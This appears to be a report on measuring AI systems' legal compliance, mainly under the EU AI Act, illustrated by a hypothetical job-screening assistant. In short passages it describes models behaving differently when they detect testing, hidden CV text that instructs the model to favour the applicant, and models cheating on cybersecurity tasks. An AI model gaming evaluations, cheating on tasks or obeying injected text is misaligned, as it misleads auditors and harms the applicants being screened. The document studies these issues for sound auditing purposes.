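# Measuring the Compliance of Opaque and Unpredictable AI Systems

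## Why compliance is hard to measure in opaque, varied and unpredictable systems

Measuring an AI system's compliance means establishing, with evidence, whether the system meets the legal requirements that apply to it. This is usually called auditing. Engineers inside the company do it, as do customers checking a supplier, outside firms and public authorities. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence et al., 2024) cites the engineering association IEEE's definition of an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for obtaining information and assessing it objectively, "to determine the extent to which specified requirements are fulfilled".

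Demand for audits of AI systems is recent. New York City requires bias audits of AI tools for hiring. The European Union published its AI Act in July 2024, and Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, call it the first transnational AI regulation with concrete enforcement measures. Such laws require systems to be accurate, robust or free of bias, so someone has to check whether a given product meets the requirements. Inspectors have long done this for machines, but in some respects their methods are harder to apply to AI systems. The difficulties are easier to see after looking at a case where the methods work well.

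### From a requirement to a conclusion

An audit has six parts, starting with the requirement, which is the text of the law. Requirements are usually general. Article 15 of the AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no number. From the requirement, the auditor derives a compliance claim, a statement about the system that evidence can show to be true or false. The metric is the quantity the auditor measures to test the claim, and the acceptance threshold is the value of the metric at which the system passes. The auditor then gathers evidence from tests, records or inspection and reaches a conclusion about whether the system complies. An error in any part undermines the conclusion. For example, if the metric is wrong, even a thousand careful tests can't show whether the system complies with the law.

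For a lift, a test result can be reliably linked to a legal requirement. Suppose, simplifying the real rules, that the law requires a lift to stay safe when overloaded. The claim is that the brake stops and holds a descending car at 125% of its rated load. The metric is the distance the car travels after the brake closes, and the threshold is a figure in a technical standard. An inspector loads the car with weights, runs it and measures that distance. One afternoon's evidence supports a conclusion about years of use because engineers can use physics to predict how the brake will behave in conditions the inspector did not test. A brake that holds at 125% will also hold at 60%. It works consistently from day to day, and engineers know how fast it wears well enough to set the date of the next inspection. It also behaves the same way with test weights as with passengers.

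Software is harder to assess because a program may handle one input and fail on the next. Developers of conventional avionics software, which runs an aircraft's controls and instruments, address this through traceability. They write down what the software must do, break that down into detailed requirements, and record which code implements each requirement and which tests exercise that code. An assessor can follow the record in both directions to find requirements that have no code and code that should not be there because no requirement calls for it. The assessor's conclusion then rests as much on reading as on testing, because a person wrote each line for a documented reason.

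Engineers build most current AI by deep learning, which means adjusting a very large set of numbers until the system performs well on examples. In *When Code Isn't Law*, Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2024) argue that such systems cannot be directly analysed, specified or audited against regulations as past technologies could, because their behaviour emerges from training rather than being designed.

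### The screening assistant

In a hypothetical example, a software company sells a screening assistant to employers who receive more job applications than their recruiters can read. The assistant takes a CV and a job description and recommends either rejection or closer review by a recruiter. Under the AI Act, the software company is the provider (the organisation that puts an AI system on the market), and an employer who uses the assistant is a deployer.

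The provider rents access to another company's language model and adds its own converter that turns uploaded files into plain text, a page of instructions for the model, a store of each employer's criteria, and a short rule that turns the model's score into a recommendation.

To test the requirement of accuracy, an auditor could start with the claim that the assistant seldom rejects people who meet every stated condition for the job. The metric could be the share of such applicants whom it recommends rejecting, with a threshold of 5%. The auditor collects 1,000 past applications from people whom experienced recruiters judged qualified, feeds them in and counts 30 rejections. That is 3%, with a sampling error of about one percentage point either way. The assistant passes, and on paper the audit looks much like the lift's.

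### Opacity and heterogeneity

Opacity means that nobody can find the reasons for an output by inspecting the model. An auditor who looked inside the language model would find billions of numbers and no line that deals with career breaks. The model will produce an explanation on request, but that explanation is another output and may not describe how the recommendation came about. Opacity therefore weakens the evidence for compliance. Avionics assessors rely most on reading the design, but the auditor mostly can't do that and has to rely on tests instead. This affects claims about reasons more than claims about results. The auditor can count how many qualified applicants the assistant rejected, but it is much harder to establish whether a gap in employment counted against one of them.

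An opaque AI system can still be audited. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists opacity among the main technical barriers to auditability, but it defines a system as auditable if outsiders can evaluate it systematically against set standards, "regardless of whether the system is inherently transparent or explainable". Documents, logs and traceable data can make up for some of the opacity, and how much depends on the access the auditor gets.

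Heterogeneity means that AI systems differ in kind and that a single system often combines unlike parts. Differences in kind make it hard to set a common metric and threshold. A hiring tool, a tumour detector and a chatbot for tax questions share hardly any measure of success, so a standard meant for all of them tends to stay abstract. Even within one system, as Guha and colleagues point out, fairness, privacy and accuracy each need completely different metrics, and each metric requires the company to have kept different data.

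A claim of compliance is weaker when a system is assembled from parts, because it becomes unclear what the claim is about. If the screening assistant rejects a nurse after the converter has dropped the second page of her CV, the language model made no mistake, and testing it alone would never reveal the fault. The screening assistant is a simple case, but Marino and Lane (2026) observe in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* that AI systems now routinely contain dozens of models, often from outside suppliers. Guha and colleagues note that a large online platform may run dozens of algorithms in parallel, and that auditors could struggle to isolate any one of them, or spend heavily on examining them all when they needed to know how the whole system behaves.

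### Five sources of unpredictability

People call AI systems unpredictable for at least five reasons. We need to distinguish them because a remedy for one can be useless against another.

*Run-to-run variation* is the difference between a system's outputs when it receives the same input more than once. Language models commonly pick each next word by a weighted random draw, so the assistant may reject an applicant and then pass her five minutes later. Each applicant therefore has a probability of being rejected rather than a fixed result, and the auditor's 30 rejections might have been 26 or 35 on another run. The auditor can account for this variation by repeating the test, but that takes more time and computation.

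*Prompt sensitivity* is the difference between outputs when the wording or format of an input changes but its meaning does not. For example, the assistant gives different scores to two applicants with the same career because one describes it under "Work experience" and the other uses a table headed "Employment history". Running the same 1,000 files ten times will not reveal this, since every repetition uses the same wording. The claim about qualified applicants must therefore specify the range of formats and phrasings for which it holds, because qualifications alone do not determine the score.

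*Rare failures* affect so few inputs that a test of ordinary size will probably miss them. If one application in 20,000 triggers an absurd and unlawful rejection, a test on 1,000 applications has only about a 5% chance of including one. An employer that processes enough applications will still encounter the failure, so a clean test record is not enough evidence that the system complies. The lift inspector did not have this problem, because a brake that holds at 125% also holds at 61%.

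*Drift* is change over time in a system's inputs or behaviour after the test. For example, the supplier might replace the language model with a newer version, or applicants might start using chatbots to write their CVs. The auditor's evidence was good when it was collected, but it no longer supports the conclusion, which the provider may still be showing to customers. Marino and Lane think this will happen to most manual audits of AI, because the system is likely to have changed by the time the assessors finish.

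*Behaviour that depends on being tested* makes test results a less reliable guide to behaviour in real use. A model may recognise that it is probably being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and act differently as a result. Suppose the 1,000 test files look a little too tidy, and the assistant handles them with more care than real ones. The 3% is then accurate for the test files but not for real ones, and testing more tidy files would make the estimate more precise without correcting this difference.

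### What the Commission saw in 2020

The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which predates the AI Act, lists opacity, complexity, unpredictability and partially autonomous behaviour as characteristics of AI that "may make it hard to verify compliance" with EU rules that protect fundamental rights. According to the paper, authorities and affected people might have no means of checking how a decision was made, and therefore whether it was lawful.

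The Commission also noted that EU product safety law dealt mainly with risks present when a product goes on the market, but that software updates and machine learning can introduce new risks afterwards.

Its proposals follow the chain fairly closely. To address opacity, the Commission wanted records of the training data and of the methods used to build and test a system. It also wanted a conformity assessment before sale, the EU product law procedure in which a provider or an outside body establishes that a product meets the legal requirements. It accepted that systems that learn in use might need repeated assessments, and it thought AI for recruitment should always count as high-risk. The Commission also suggested requiring that outcomes be reproducible, which shows how much the older picture of software still shaped its thinking. Avionics software can meet that requirement, but if it is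 read literally, the screening assistant fails it because of run-to-run variation alone.

### The claim that compliance cannot be measured

Marino and Lane, surveying the objections, report the view that compliance with the AI Act will be difficult or even impossible to measure because there are no agreed benchmarks for concepts such as bias and interpretability. They attribute this view to the legal scholars Almada and Petit (2022), in *The EU AI Act*. For large language models in particular, they quote a stronger claim, citing Judge and colleagues among others, that it is "impossible to demonstrate compliance with a given regulatory specification". The first argument concerns the lack of metrics and thresholds, while the second concerns evidence.

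Compliance is hard to measure partly because of how the AI Act was designed. In the journal version of *The EU AI Act*, Almada and Petit (2025) argue that the Act combines two traditions of EU law, product safety and the protection of fundamental rights, and that this combination can fail if it ignores the structural differences between them. The IACL-AIDC Blog's *The EU AI Act* illustrates these differences by comparing the Act with EU toy safety rules, which contain limit values and lists of banned substances. The AI Act is also a product law, but it has almost no quantified criteria, because rights are hard to quantify and lawyers consider them case by case. In *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights*, Grozdanovski and De Cooman find that the Act's drafters relied more on the EU's values and existing legislation than on empirical knowledge.

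Guha and colleagues show that different auditors will interpret a rule that a system must "not discriminate" in very different ways. If the law names one fairness metric instead, a system may satisfy it and still be biased in some other respect. In the worst case, the metric makes disparities larger, because some definitions of fairness are statistically incompatible. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. An assistant that screens them without mistakes passes 60 men and 40 women. It treats qualified men and women identically but passes the two groups at unequal rates. Testing can't determine whether the law requires equal treatment of qualified applicants or equal pass rates.

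That objection is serious, but people can choose which measure to use. New York City twice delayed enforcing its hiring law because it received so many comments and requests for clarification about what the audit required. In April 2023 it published a final rule that specified the metrics. The rule remained disputed and may well be a poor one, but auditors could calculate the metrics it required.

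Older fields took decades to develop standards and put them into use. Guha and colleagues recount that financial audits go back to the mid-nineteenth century, but the United States standardised its financial accounting only in the twentieth, as regulators responded to the crash of 1929. US agencies began research on automated fingerprint matching in 1967. A first standard followed in 1986, and ten-finger collection at all visa posts and US airports began only in 2008. People treat kitchen hygiene as measurable even though inspectors can disagree about it. Guha and colleagues point to a study in which health inspectors who observed identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time on whether to cite a major violation.

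The argument about evidence is right if "demonstrate" means what it does in avionics, because nobody can trace the assistant's recommendations to written requirements. But there are other ways to support a claim. Drug regulators rely on trial results to approve medicines whose mechanism is partly unknown and whose effects vary from patient to patient. The auditor's 3% is similar evidence, an estimate with a margin of error. Judge and colleagues themselves do not want to discard the model of expert-agency oversight that has worked in aviation and nuclear power.

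The comparison with medicines weakens for two of the five sources of difficulty, drift and test-dependent behaviour, and methods borrowed from other industries help least with these. A manufacturer does not change the compound in a tablet overnight and keep the same label, and a tablet does not behave better because it is in a trial. Marino and Lane propose automating the audit to deal with drift. One algorithm, the Inspector, would check the system continually, and another, the Mechanic, would repair the problems it finds. They concede that if researchers have no method for measuring a requirement, the Inspector cannot measure it either.

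"Impossible" is therefore too strong as a general verdict, and it fits some systems much better than others. Guha and colleagues, whom Marino and Lane cite among the sceptics, think audits may be infeasible for platforms or for systems under constant revision. They consider discrete tools, such as those for hiring or credit decisions, potentially well suited to auditing. The screening assistant is close to the end of this range where audits are most feasible.

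### The law in December 2026

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It prohibits some practices, sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, imposes transparency duties on certain others and leaves the rest alone. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as the language model inside the screening assistant. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product covered by Annex I or a safety component of one, or because its use is listed in Annex III, as hiring is. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, govern their data, keep technical documentation and logs, provide for human oversight and meet the accuracy requirement. They must also complete a conformity assessment before sale. An independent organisation, called a notified body, carries out some of these assessments, but the Act as published in 2024 leaves the assessment of hiring tools to the provider.

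The Council and the Parliament amended the Act in 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The current main dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated on 21 October 2026.

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | General-purpose AI models |
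| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk systems listed in Annex III, including hiring tools |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in regulated products under Annex I |

Before the amendment, the rules for high-risk AI were due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027. A lack of harmonised standards was one of the official reasons for the delay. These are European technical standards, and once a standard's reference appears in the EU's Official Journal, those who follow it are presumed to comply. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to produce standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose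 models, and pointed companies to a code of practice, which carries no presumption of compliance.

Raposo (2026) regards the amendment as mostly cosmetic, writing in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that Brussels only bought itself more time. That seems fair so far when it comes to measurement, since the one finished standard covers how a provider runs its organisation. The company behind the screening assistant has until 2 December 2027 to comply, but no harmonised standard yet specifies which of the assistant's errors it should count, or how many are too many.

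## Turning a legal requirement into a measurable claim

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The provider must declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Under Annex IV, the provider must also justify its metrics in the technical documentation and give the accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom the system will be used. But the law leaves open what the metrics should measure and how good the results have to be.

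Even the word "accuracy" is ambiguous. In machine learning it means the share of a system's outputs that are correct. The Commission, in its request for standards, used it more broadly for the "capability of the AI system to perform the task" its designers intended, and warned against confusing this with statistical accuracy. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) argues that getting from this idea to a pass or a fail takes four choices: selecting metrics, balancing them, measuring them on representative data and setting a threshold. Each of these technical choices also affects which errors people will have to put up with.

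### Selecting and balancing metrics

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues use the example of software that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in images of moles. One app claims 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well without ever finding a case. Accuracy also counts both kinds of error equally, even though a false alarm leads to an unnecessary examination and some anxiety, while a missed melanoma may go untreated. A developer could give missed cases more weight, but choosing the weight means deciding how many unnecessary examinations are as bad as one death, and it is controversial whether anyone can make that comparison at all.

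Hiring raises the same problem. Suppose an employer receives 10,000 applications, 500 of them from qualified people. A tool that rejects everyone is right about the other 9,500, so it is 95% accurate even though it rejects every qualified person. The table compares this tool with three other imaginary ones. Precision is the share of qualified people among those the tool passes on to a recruiter. Recall is the share of qualified people whom the tool passes on. F1 combines precision and recall into one score between 0 and 1.

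| Tool | Qualified people passed on | Unqualified people passed on | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everyone | 0 | 0 | 95% | none | 0% | 0 |
| Passes everyone | 500 | 9,500 | 5% | 5% | 100% | 0.10 |
| Strict | 350 | 100 | 97.5% | 78% | 70% | 0.74 |
| Lenient | 495 | 950 | 90.5% | 34% | 99% | 0.51 |

The strict tool beats the lenient one on accuracy, precision and F1, but it rejects 150 qualified people, while the lenient tool rejects five. The lenient tool is even less accurate than the one that rejects everybody. An auditor who used accuracy as the metric would push the provider towards the product that rejects more qualified applicants.

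F1 belongs to a family of scores with an adjustable setting, β (beta), that controls how heavily recall counts:

F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

With β at 1, which gives F1, the strict tool scores 0.74 and the lenient tool 0.51. With β at 2 they score almost the same, and with β at 3 the lenient tool leads by 0.83 to 0.71, though neither tool has changed. The effect of β is not proportional, so even a developer who knows how much more recall should matter will find it hard to choose the right setting. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that outsiders who see only the final score have to work much harder to recover the value judgement behind it.

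Reporting the metrics separately makes that judgement easier to see, but somebody still has to set a threshold for each one. For the screening assistant, the metrics divide fairly naturally. Rejecting qualified people harms the applicants whom the Act is meant to protect, so that metric belongs in the compliance claim. Forwarding unqualified people mostly wastes recruiters' time, which the employer will notice without an auditor. The auditor should still report it, because a tool that forwards everyone would satisfy the compliance claim but be useless.

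### Measuring on representative data

The result also depends on the test data. Melanoma looks different in different populations, and images vary with the device that took them. Developers commonly use stratified sampling, splitting their data so that chosen characteristics, such as sex or diagnosis, occur in the same proportions in each part. Doing this for several characteristics at once takes a very large dataset, so developers often match each characteristic separately. A test set can then have the right share of women and the right share of black patients but hardly any black women, and nobody would notice if the system failed them. If images of the same patient are in both the training data and the test data, the test no longer measures how well the system handles new patients.

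Hiring averages can hide failures in the same way. Suppose 20 of the 500 qualified applicants have foreign degrees, and the assistant wrongly rejects five of those 20 and nobody else. It rejects 1% of qualified applicants overall, but 25% of those with foreign degrees. The auditor will find this only if someone recorded where applicants studied.

The auditor also needs enough qualified people in the test. A random sample of 1,000 applications would include only about 50, which is too few to measure a rate of 1%, because 1% of 50 is less than one person. It therefore makes sense to collect files from people whom experienced recruiters have already judged qualified. But if those recruiters tended to overlook people with unusual careers, such people will be missing from the test too.

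Auditors can use bootstrapping to see how much a result depends on which files were sampled. They draw many new test sets at random from the files they have and check how much the score varies. They can't use this method to learn anything about a group missing from the original files.

### Setting the threshold

An obvious way to set a threshold is to compare the system with the people who do the job now. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think a melanoma detector's role determines whether it should match the average dermatologist or the best one. If it replaces the yearly check-ups that dermatologists give high-risk patients, it should do better than the dermatologists. If it only supplements visits to a general practitioner, a lower level of performance may be enough. When there is no existing procedure, someone has to decide directly how much harm is acceptable.

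The comparison still has to produce a number. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao et al., 2026) catalogues the technical gaps that keep systems from meeting the Act's requirements. It treats a threshold as missing if the standard is only "better than baseline", or if the threshold covers the model but not the rest of the system.

The full compliance claim for the screening assistant is that *the assistant wrongly rejects at most 1% of qualified applicants*. "Qualified" means that the applicant meets every condition stated for the job, and the claim covers the recommendation of the whole product. With 500 qualified applicants, it allows five wrong rejections. The hypothetical provider chose the 1% limit itself, and it is stricter than the 5% considered earlier. With 30 wrong rejections in 1,000 files, the assistant would pass at 5% but fail at 1%. Showing that a rate is this low takes careful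 statistics, and the auditor needs a rule for results close to the threshold.

### Robustness of what, and to what

Researchers use "robustness" to mean several things, including resistance to attacks, tolerance of blurred images and good performance on unfamiliar data. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, make the term testable by asking which aspect of the system's performance must stay stable ("robustness of what") and which changes it must withstand ("robustness to what"). The provider also has to say how much deterioration it will tolerate, and it should tolerate less where the risks are higher.

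*Measuring the Compliance of Opaque and Unpredictable AI Systems* compares two studies of AI models that detect disease in medical images. Both models were convolutional neural networks, a common design for image recognition, and both research teams measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random diseased case than to a random healthy one. One model detected kidney cancer in tissue slides, where deliberate tampering is a plausible risk, so the researchers tested it with six kinds of adversarial attack, each at three strengths. These attacks make small changes to an image to cause a wrong answer. The other model detected signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Its developers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones to find out whether it worked on a different population. Each team tested for the main risk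 to its own model, which the other team's test would have missed.

The share of qualified applicants that the screening assistant rejects must stay stable when CVs vary. The changes should include those that real applicants introduce, such as scanned pages, two-column layouts, spelling mistakes and unusual job titles. They should also include manipulation, such as hidden text that instructs the model to recommend the CV's author. A robustness claim could then be that the assistant still rejects at most 1% of qualified applicants when the same CVs arrive as scans.

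Even a stable rate can hide arbitrary treatment of individuals. Suppose the assistant rejects five of the 500 qualified people when they all send PDFs, and a different five when they all send Word files. The rate is 1% both times, but the file format decided the outcome for ten people. An auditor can detect this by counting the applicants whose recommendation changes with the format. Neither measure is enough without an accuracy result, because a tool that rejects everyone gives the same rate and the same recommendations for both formats.

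### Why one metric cannot serve all systems

Tamponi and colleagues find that the right robustness test depends on the use, the data and the model. Images can be noisy or blurred, for example, while a text can vary in its characters, words or sentences. These differences also affect the choice of accuracy metric.

| System | Possible performance metric | Changes to test against |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney cancer detector | AUROC | Deliberately altered images |
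| Tuberculosis detector | AUROC | Patients from another population |
| Machine translation | Similarity to human translations | Typing errors, changes of style |
| Advice chatbot | Share of attacks that fail | Attempts to extract prohibited advice |
| Screening assistant | Share of qualified applicants rejected | File formats, layouts, wording |

Some metrics are plainly wrong for the system being measured. Driouich and colleagues give the example of applying root-mean-square error, which measures how far numerical predictions are from the true values, to a system that generates text. Two systems can also share the same metrics but need opposite priorities. In a video filter for children, it is better to block some harmless videos than to show a harmful one, so precision in identifying safe videos matters most. A shop that wants to catch as many shoplifters as possible may accept false alarms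 to get high recall.

One product can need several metrics. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) divides recruitment software into stages. The software extracts information from CVs, converts it into numerical form, scores the applicants and produces a shortlist, and then a recruiter decides. An engineer could test extraction by counting the qualifications the software missed, and test the shortlist by checking whether the best candidates are near the top. These results help locate a fault, but they can't replace the 1% claim, because an applicant may lose a job through an error at any stage.

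### Can a provider declare an easy number?

If the law gives no threshold, the provider could simply pick one that its system already meets. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, propose that providers declare their thresholds and show how they derived them. They turn the Act's technical requirements into 43 automated checks that run before, during and after the release of a system. For robustness, they calculate the threshold as follows:

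τ_deploy = max(τ_floor, τ_baseline − δ)

Here τ_baseline is the pass rate the provider claimed in its technical documentation, and δ is the largest drop it will tolerate. The floor, τ_floor, is a minimum for the field, taken from a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard. If the provider claimed 97%, tolerates a drop of two percentage points and works in a field with a floor of 90%, the threshold is 95%. The software stores all three inputs with their sources, so an assessor can see where the 95% came from and dispute it.

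A provider that wants an easier test could claim only 85% in its documentation, or claim 97% and set δ at ten points. Either way the threshold falls to the 90% floor, which is the only real protection. Paul and Nandy include a second check that the threshold is not below the floor, but it is useful only if someone has entered the threshold by hand. A threshold calculated with the formula always passes, because the formula takes the larger of two numbers, one of which is the floor.

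No harmonised standard yet sets a minimum accuracy for the screening assistant, and a provider who can choose among benchmarks may choose an undemanding one. The provider must state the assistant's accuracy in the instructions for use, which helps a little because customers may prefer a better figure. However, the customer is the employer, who loses little if the assistant rejects one qualified nurse and finds another, and the rejected nurse will probably never see the instructions. The authorities can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but they too would have to decide what level of accuracy is appropriate.

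Paul and Nandy tried their checks on two systems, an advice chatbot and a generator of marketing texts. On the chatbot, the checks reproduced all eight findings of a manual expert audit in 18 hours of work instead of 72. Of 200 attacks on the chatbot, 23% extracted its hidden instructions and 8% obtained prohibited advice. Paul and Nandy report that both results breached the threshold, but they do not give its value in describing the case, even though their method is based on declaring thresholds. They acknowledge that two systems are a small sample and that what counts as a failure depends on their own reading of the Act.

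Declaring thresholds is still worthwhile because an assessor can challenge a 10-point tolerance that is written down, but not one hidden in a script. However, it would prevent providers from choosing lenient thresholds only if someone else set the minimum standard.

### What the European standard will settle

Until the summer of 2026, the standard expected to help was prEN 18229-2, a draft on accuracy and robustness. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, told companies that the draft would be the basis for evaluating both properties once adopted. In February 2026 the working group's final version was about to go to the Commission, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (ETUC, 2026), co-produced by the European Trade Union Confederation.

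The standards committee has since moved accuracy to Part 4 of the series and robustness to Part 5. Both began as separate projects on 4 August 2026, according to the German standards body's register, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*. By July, a Luxembourg government data sheet, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), already listed prEN 18229-2 as a standard on transparency. DIN still lists Part 2 under its old title, "Accuracy and robustness", but the summary mentions only transparency. Anyone following AESIA's advice will therefore need prEN 18229-4 and prEN 18229-5.

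Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, writing before the split, expected the standard to explain how to select, measure and validate accuracy metrics and what to document. That would help the screening assistant's provider defend its choice of metric and its test data. They did not expect it to specify which errors matter most or what error rate is acceptable, because European standards bodies usually avoid such value judgements and there is no scientific consensus on thresholds across so many uses. The published scope gives no reason to expect more. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry on an EU standardisation website, says Part 4 offers requirements and guidance that are "not specific to any particular sector". An earlier description of the combined draft, also in DIN's register, had at least said the standard would provide a method for adapting general requirements to particular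 domains.

Tamponi and colleagues think general standards alone would not meet the Commission's request for, at minimum, a range of technical options that providers can choose from according to a system's purpose. They propose adding domain-specific standards that list the changes systems must withstand, and a regularly updated collection of test methods. The Commission's research centre prefers a small number of general standards, supplemented only where strictly necessary. General standards are easier to write and maintain, but judging by the two medical studies, a provider can't use them to determine which robustness test to run.

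It is also unclear whether the accuracy standard will be ready in time. When the public enquiry on the quality management standard closed in January 2026, the draft had received 1,288 comments and too few votes. The Commission announced the standard's citation in the Official Journal on 19 October, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), from the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es. At the same pace, the enquiry on the accuracy standard would have to close by about mid-March 2027 for the standard to be available when the rules for hiring tools start to apply in December.

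### New York City's formula

New York City took the opposite approach and wrote a formula into the rules for its hiring law, Local Law 144, which it has enforced since July 2023. Employers who use certain automated tools must have an independent auditor test the tools every year and must publish a summary. The auditor groups applicants by sex and by race or ethnicity and calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants whom the tool selects. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

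Suppose 6,000 men and 4,000 women apply for jobs, and the screening assistant advances 1,200 men and 600 women. The selection rates are 20% and 15%, so the impact ratio for women is 15 divided by 20, or 0.75. Local Law 144 specifies this calculation, which leaves little to dispute, but it sets no minimum ratio. US regulators have long used 0.8 as a rule of thumb for spotting possible discrimination, and an employer with a ratio of 0.75 might face a claim under other laws. Under Local Law 144, the employer can publish the figure and keep using the tool.

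Few employers seem to have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. This does not prove that the others broke the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether their tools are covered, and outsiders can't tell an employer with no covered tool from one that ignores the rules. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results may also have decided that the law did not apply to them.

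Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had not established an effective auditing regime, partly because it did not clearly define which tools it covers or who counts as an independent auditor. Enforcement was also weak. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department responsible had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied on complaints and had received only two in two years. Staff at the city's helpline misdirected 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools. A precise formula did not help much when employers could decide that it did not apply to them and the city rarely checked.

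### Construct validity

Even with perfect compliance, the impact ratio might not measure what the law is meant to address. The flawless assistant described earlier passes 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women because those are the qualified ones. Its impact ratio for women is 0.67, which looks suspicious, while a tool that selected people at random would score close to 1. The ratio is a reasonable way to find unequal outcomes that deserve investigation, but a poor measure of whether a tool treats qualified people fairly.

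Researchers call this property construct validity, meaning how well a measurement captures the concept it is meant to represent. It is weak in many AI benchmarks. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. The reviewers found recurring weaknesses in how designers defined what they were measuring, chose the tasks and scored the answers, and these weaknesses undermined the conclusions. Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models. The paper recommends that designers define the concept precisely, keep unrelated skills out of the test and explain why the score represents the concept.

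An auditor should ask for the same explanation when a provider offers a benchmark score as evidence. Suppose the screening assistant's provider reports that its language model does very well on a reading comprehension test. The test is relevant because the assistant has to understand CVs, but it probably contains no badly scanned tables or employers' criteria. The score supports a claim about reading, but it does not show whether the assistant wrongly rejects at most 1% of qualified applicants.

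The 1% claim also has weaknesses. The test relies on recruiters to decide who is qualified, so if they wrongly judge a nurse with a foreign licence to be unqualified, the test won't count her rejection as an error. The auditor can reduce this risk by having a second group of recruiters assess the same files without seeing names or the original decisions. Unfair hiring conditions are harder to deal with. If an employer requires ten years of unbroken experience, the assistant can reject every parent who took a year's leave and still meet the claim, because none of them counts as qualified. To find that problem, the auditor has to examine the employer's conditions separately.

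## Identifying the system under audit, its parts and its version

The claim that the screening assistant wrongly rejects at most 1% of qualified applicants covers the whole product, so the auditor needs to know what the product consists of. The name on the contract isn't enough to establish this, because a provider can replace half of the assistant and keep the name, and two employers who use it on the same day have different criteria stored in it.

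### The parts that determine a result

A recommendation depends on every part of the system between the uploaded file and the recruiter's decision, including the language model, which is the best-known part. The table adds two plausible parts to the example, a content filter and a tool that looks up nursing licences.

| Part | In the screening assistant | A change that could void a test result |
|---|---|---|
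| Model | The rented language model that scores each CV | The supplier switches to a newer version that gives career breaks lower scores |
| Instructions | The page that tells the model how to score | The provider adds a line about being strict with missing dates |
| Filters | The supplier's check for harmful text | The filter starts to block CVs that mention drugs |
| Retrieved documents | Each employer's stored criteria | The store returns last year's criteria for a job |
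| Tools | A lookup in a public register of nursing licences | The register moves to a new address and every lookup fails |
| Serving software | The programs that run the model and control its settings | The supplier shortens the longest input it accepts, so long CVs lose their last page |
| Other code | The file converter and the rule that turns a score into a recommendation | The provider raises the passing score from 60 to 65 |
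| Human reviewer | A recruiter who checks recommended rejections | The employer starts sending rejections automatically |

Some of these changes look harmless to the people who make them. Suppose the new filter blocks the CV of a nurse who ran a drug treatment clinic. The model then returns no score, the rule counts a missing score as zero, and the assistant recommends rejecting the nurse. The filter's developers never thought about hiring, and the provider may not know the filter exists.

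A change in the human reviewer doesn't alter the system's recommendations, so the 1% claim still holds. But if the auditor measured how many qualified applicants were ultimately rejected, that figure no longer holds once recruiters stop checking the recommendations, because it depended on them correcting some of the mistakes.

A system's instructions can change its behaviour considerably, even when they are short. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an experiment in which the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The rate of cheating, such as searching the internet for published solutions, was 33.0% under the ordinary instructions and 8.5% under the strictest, which listed the prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. However, four models cheated more under the strictest instructions.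 An auditor therefore can't assume that stricter instructions make a system safer.

### Building on a closed model

The provider of the screening assistant uses the language model through an application programming interface (API), a connection over which its software sends and receives text. The provider can't inspect the model's weights or training data, and it may not know which filters or extra instructions the supplier applies. Under the AI Act, the provider, not the supplier, must still show that the hiring tool complies.

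Article 25 of the Act requires the provider and its supplier to specify in a written agreement the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. Article 53 requires companies that offer general-purpose models to give documentation to those who build on them. But a small software firm may not get much beyond the standard documents, which contain the supplier's own account of its model.

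The provider can still test the finished product, because it controls the inputs and sees the recommendations. It can also ask for a dated version of the model that the supplier promises not to alter. But it has no direct way to confirm that the supplier is running that version.

### Why one model's results do not apply to another

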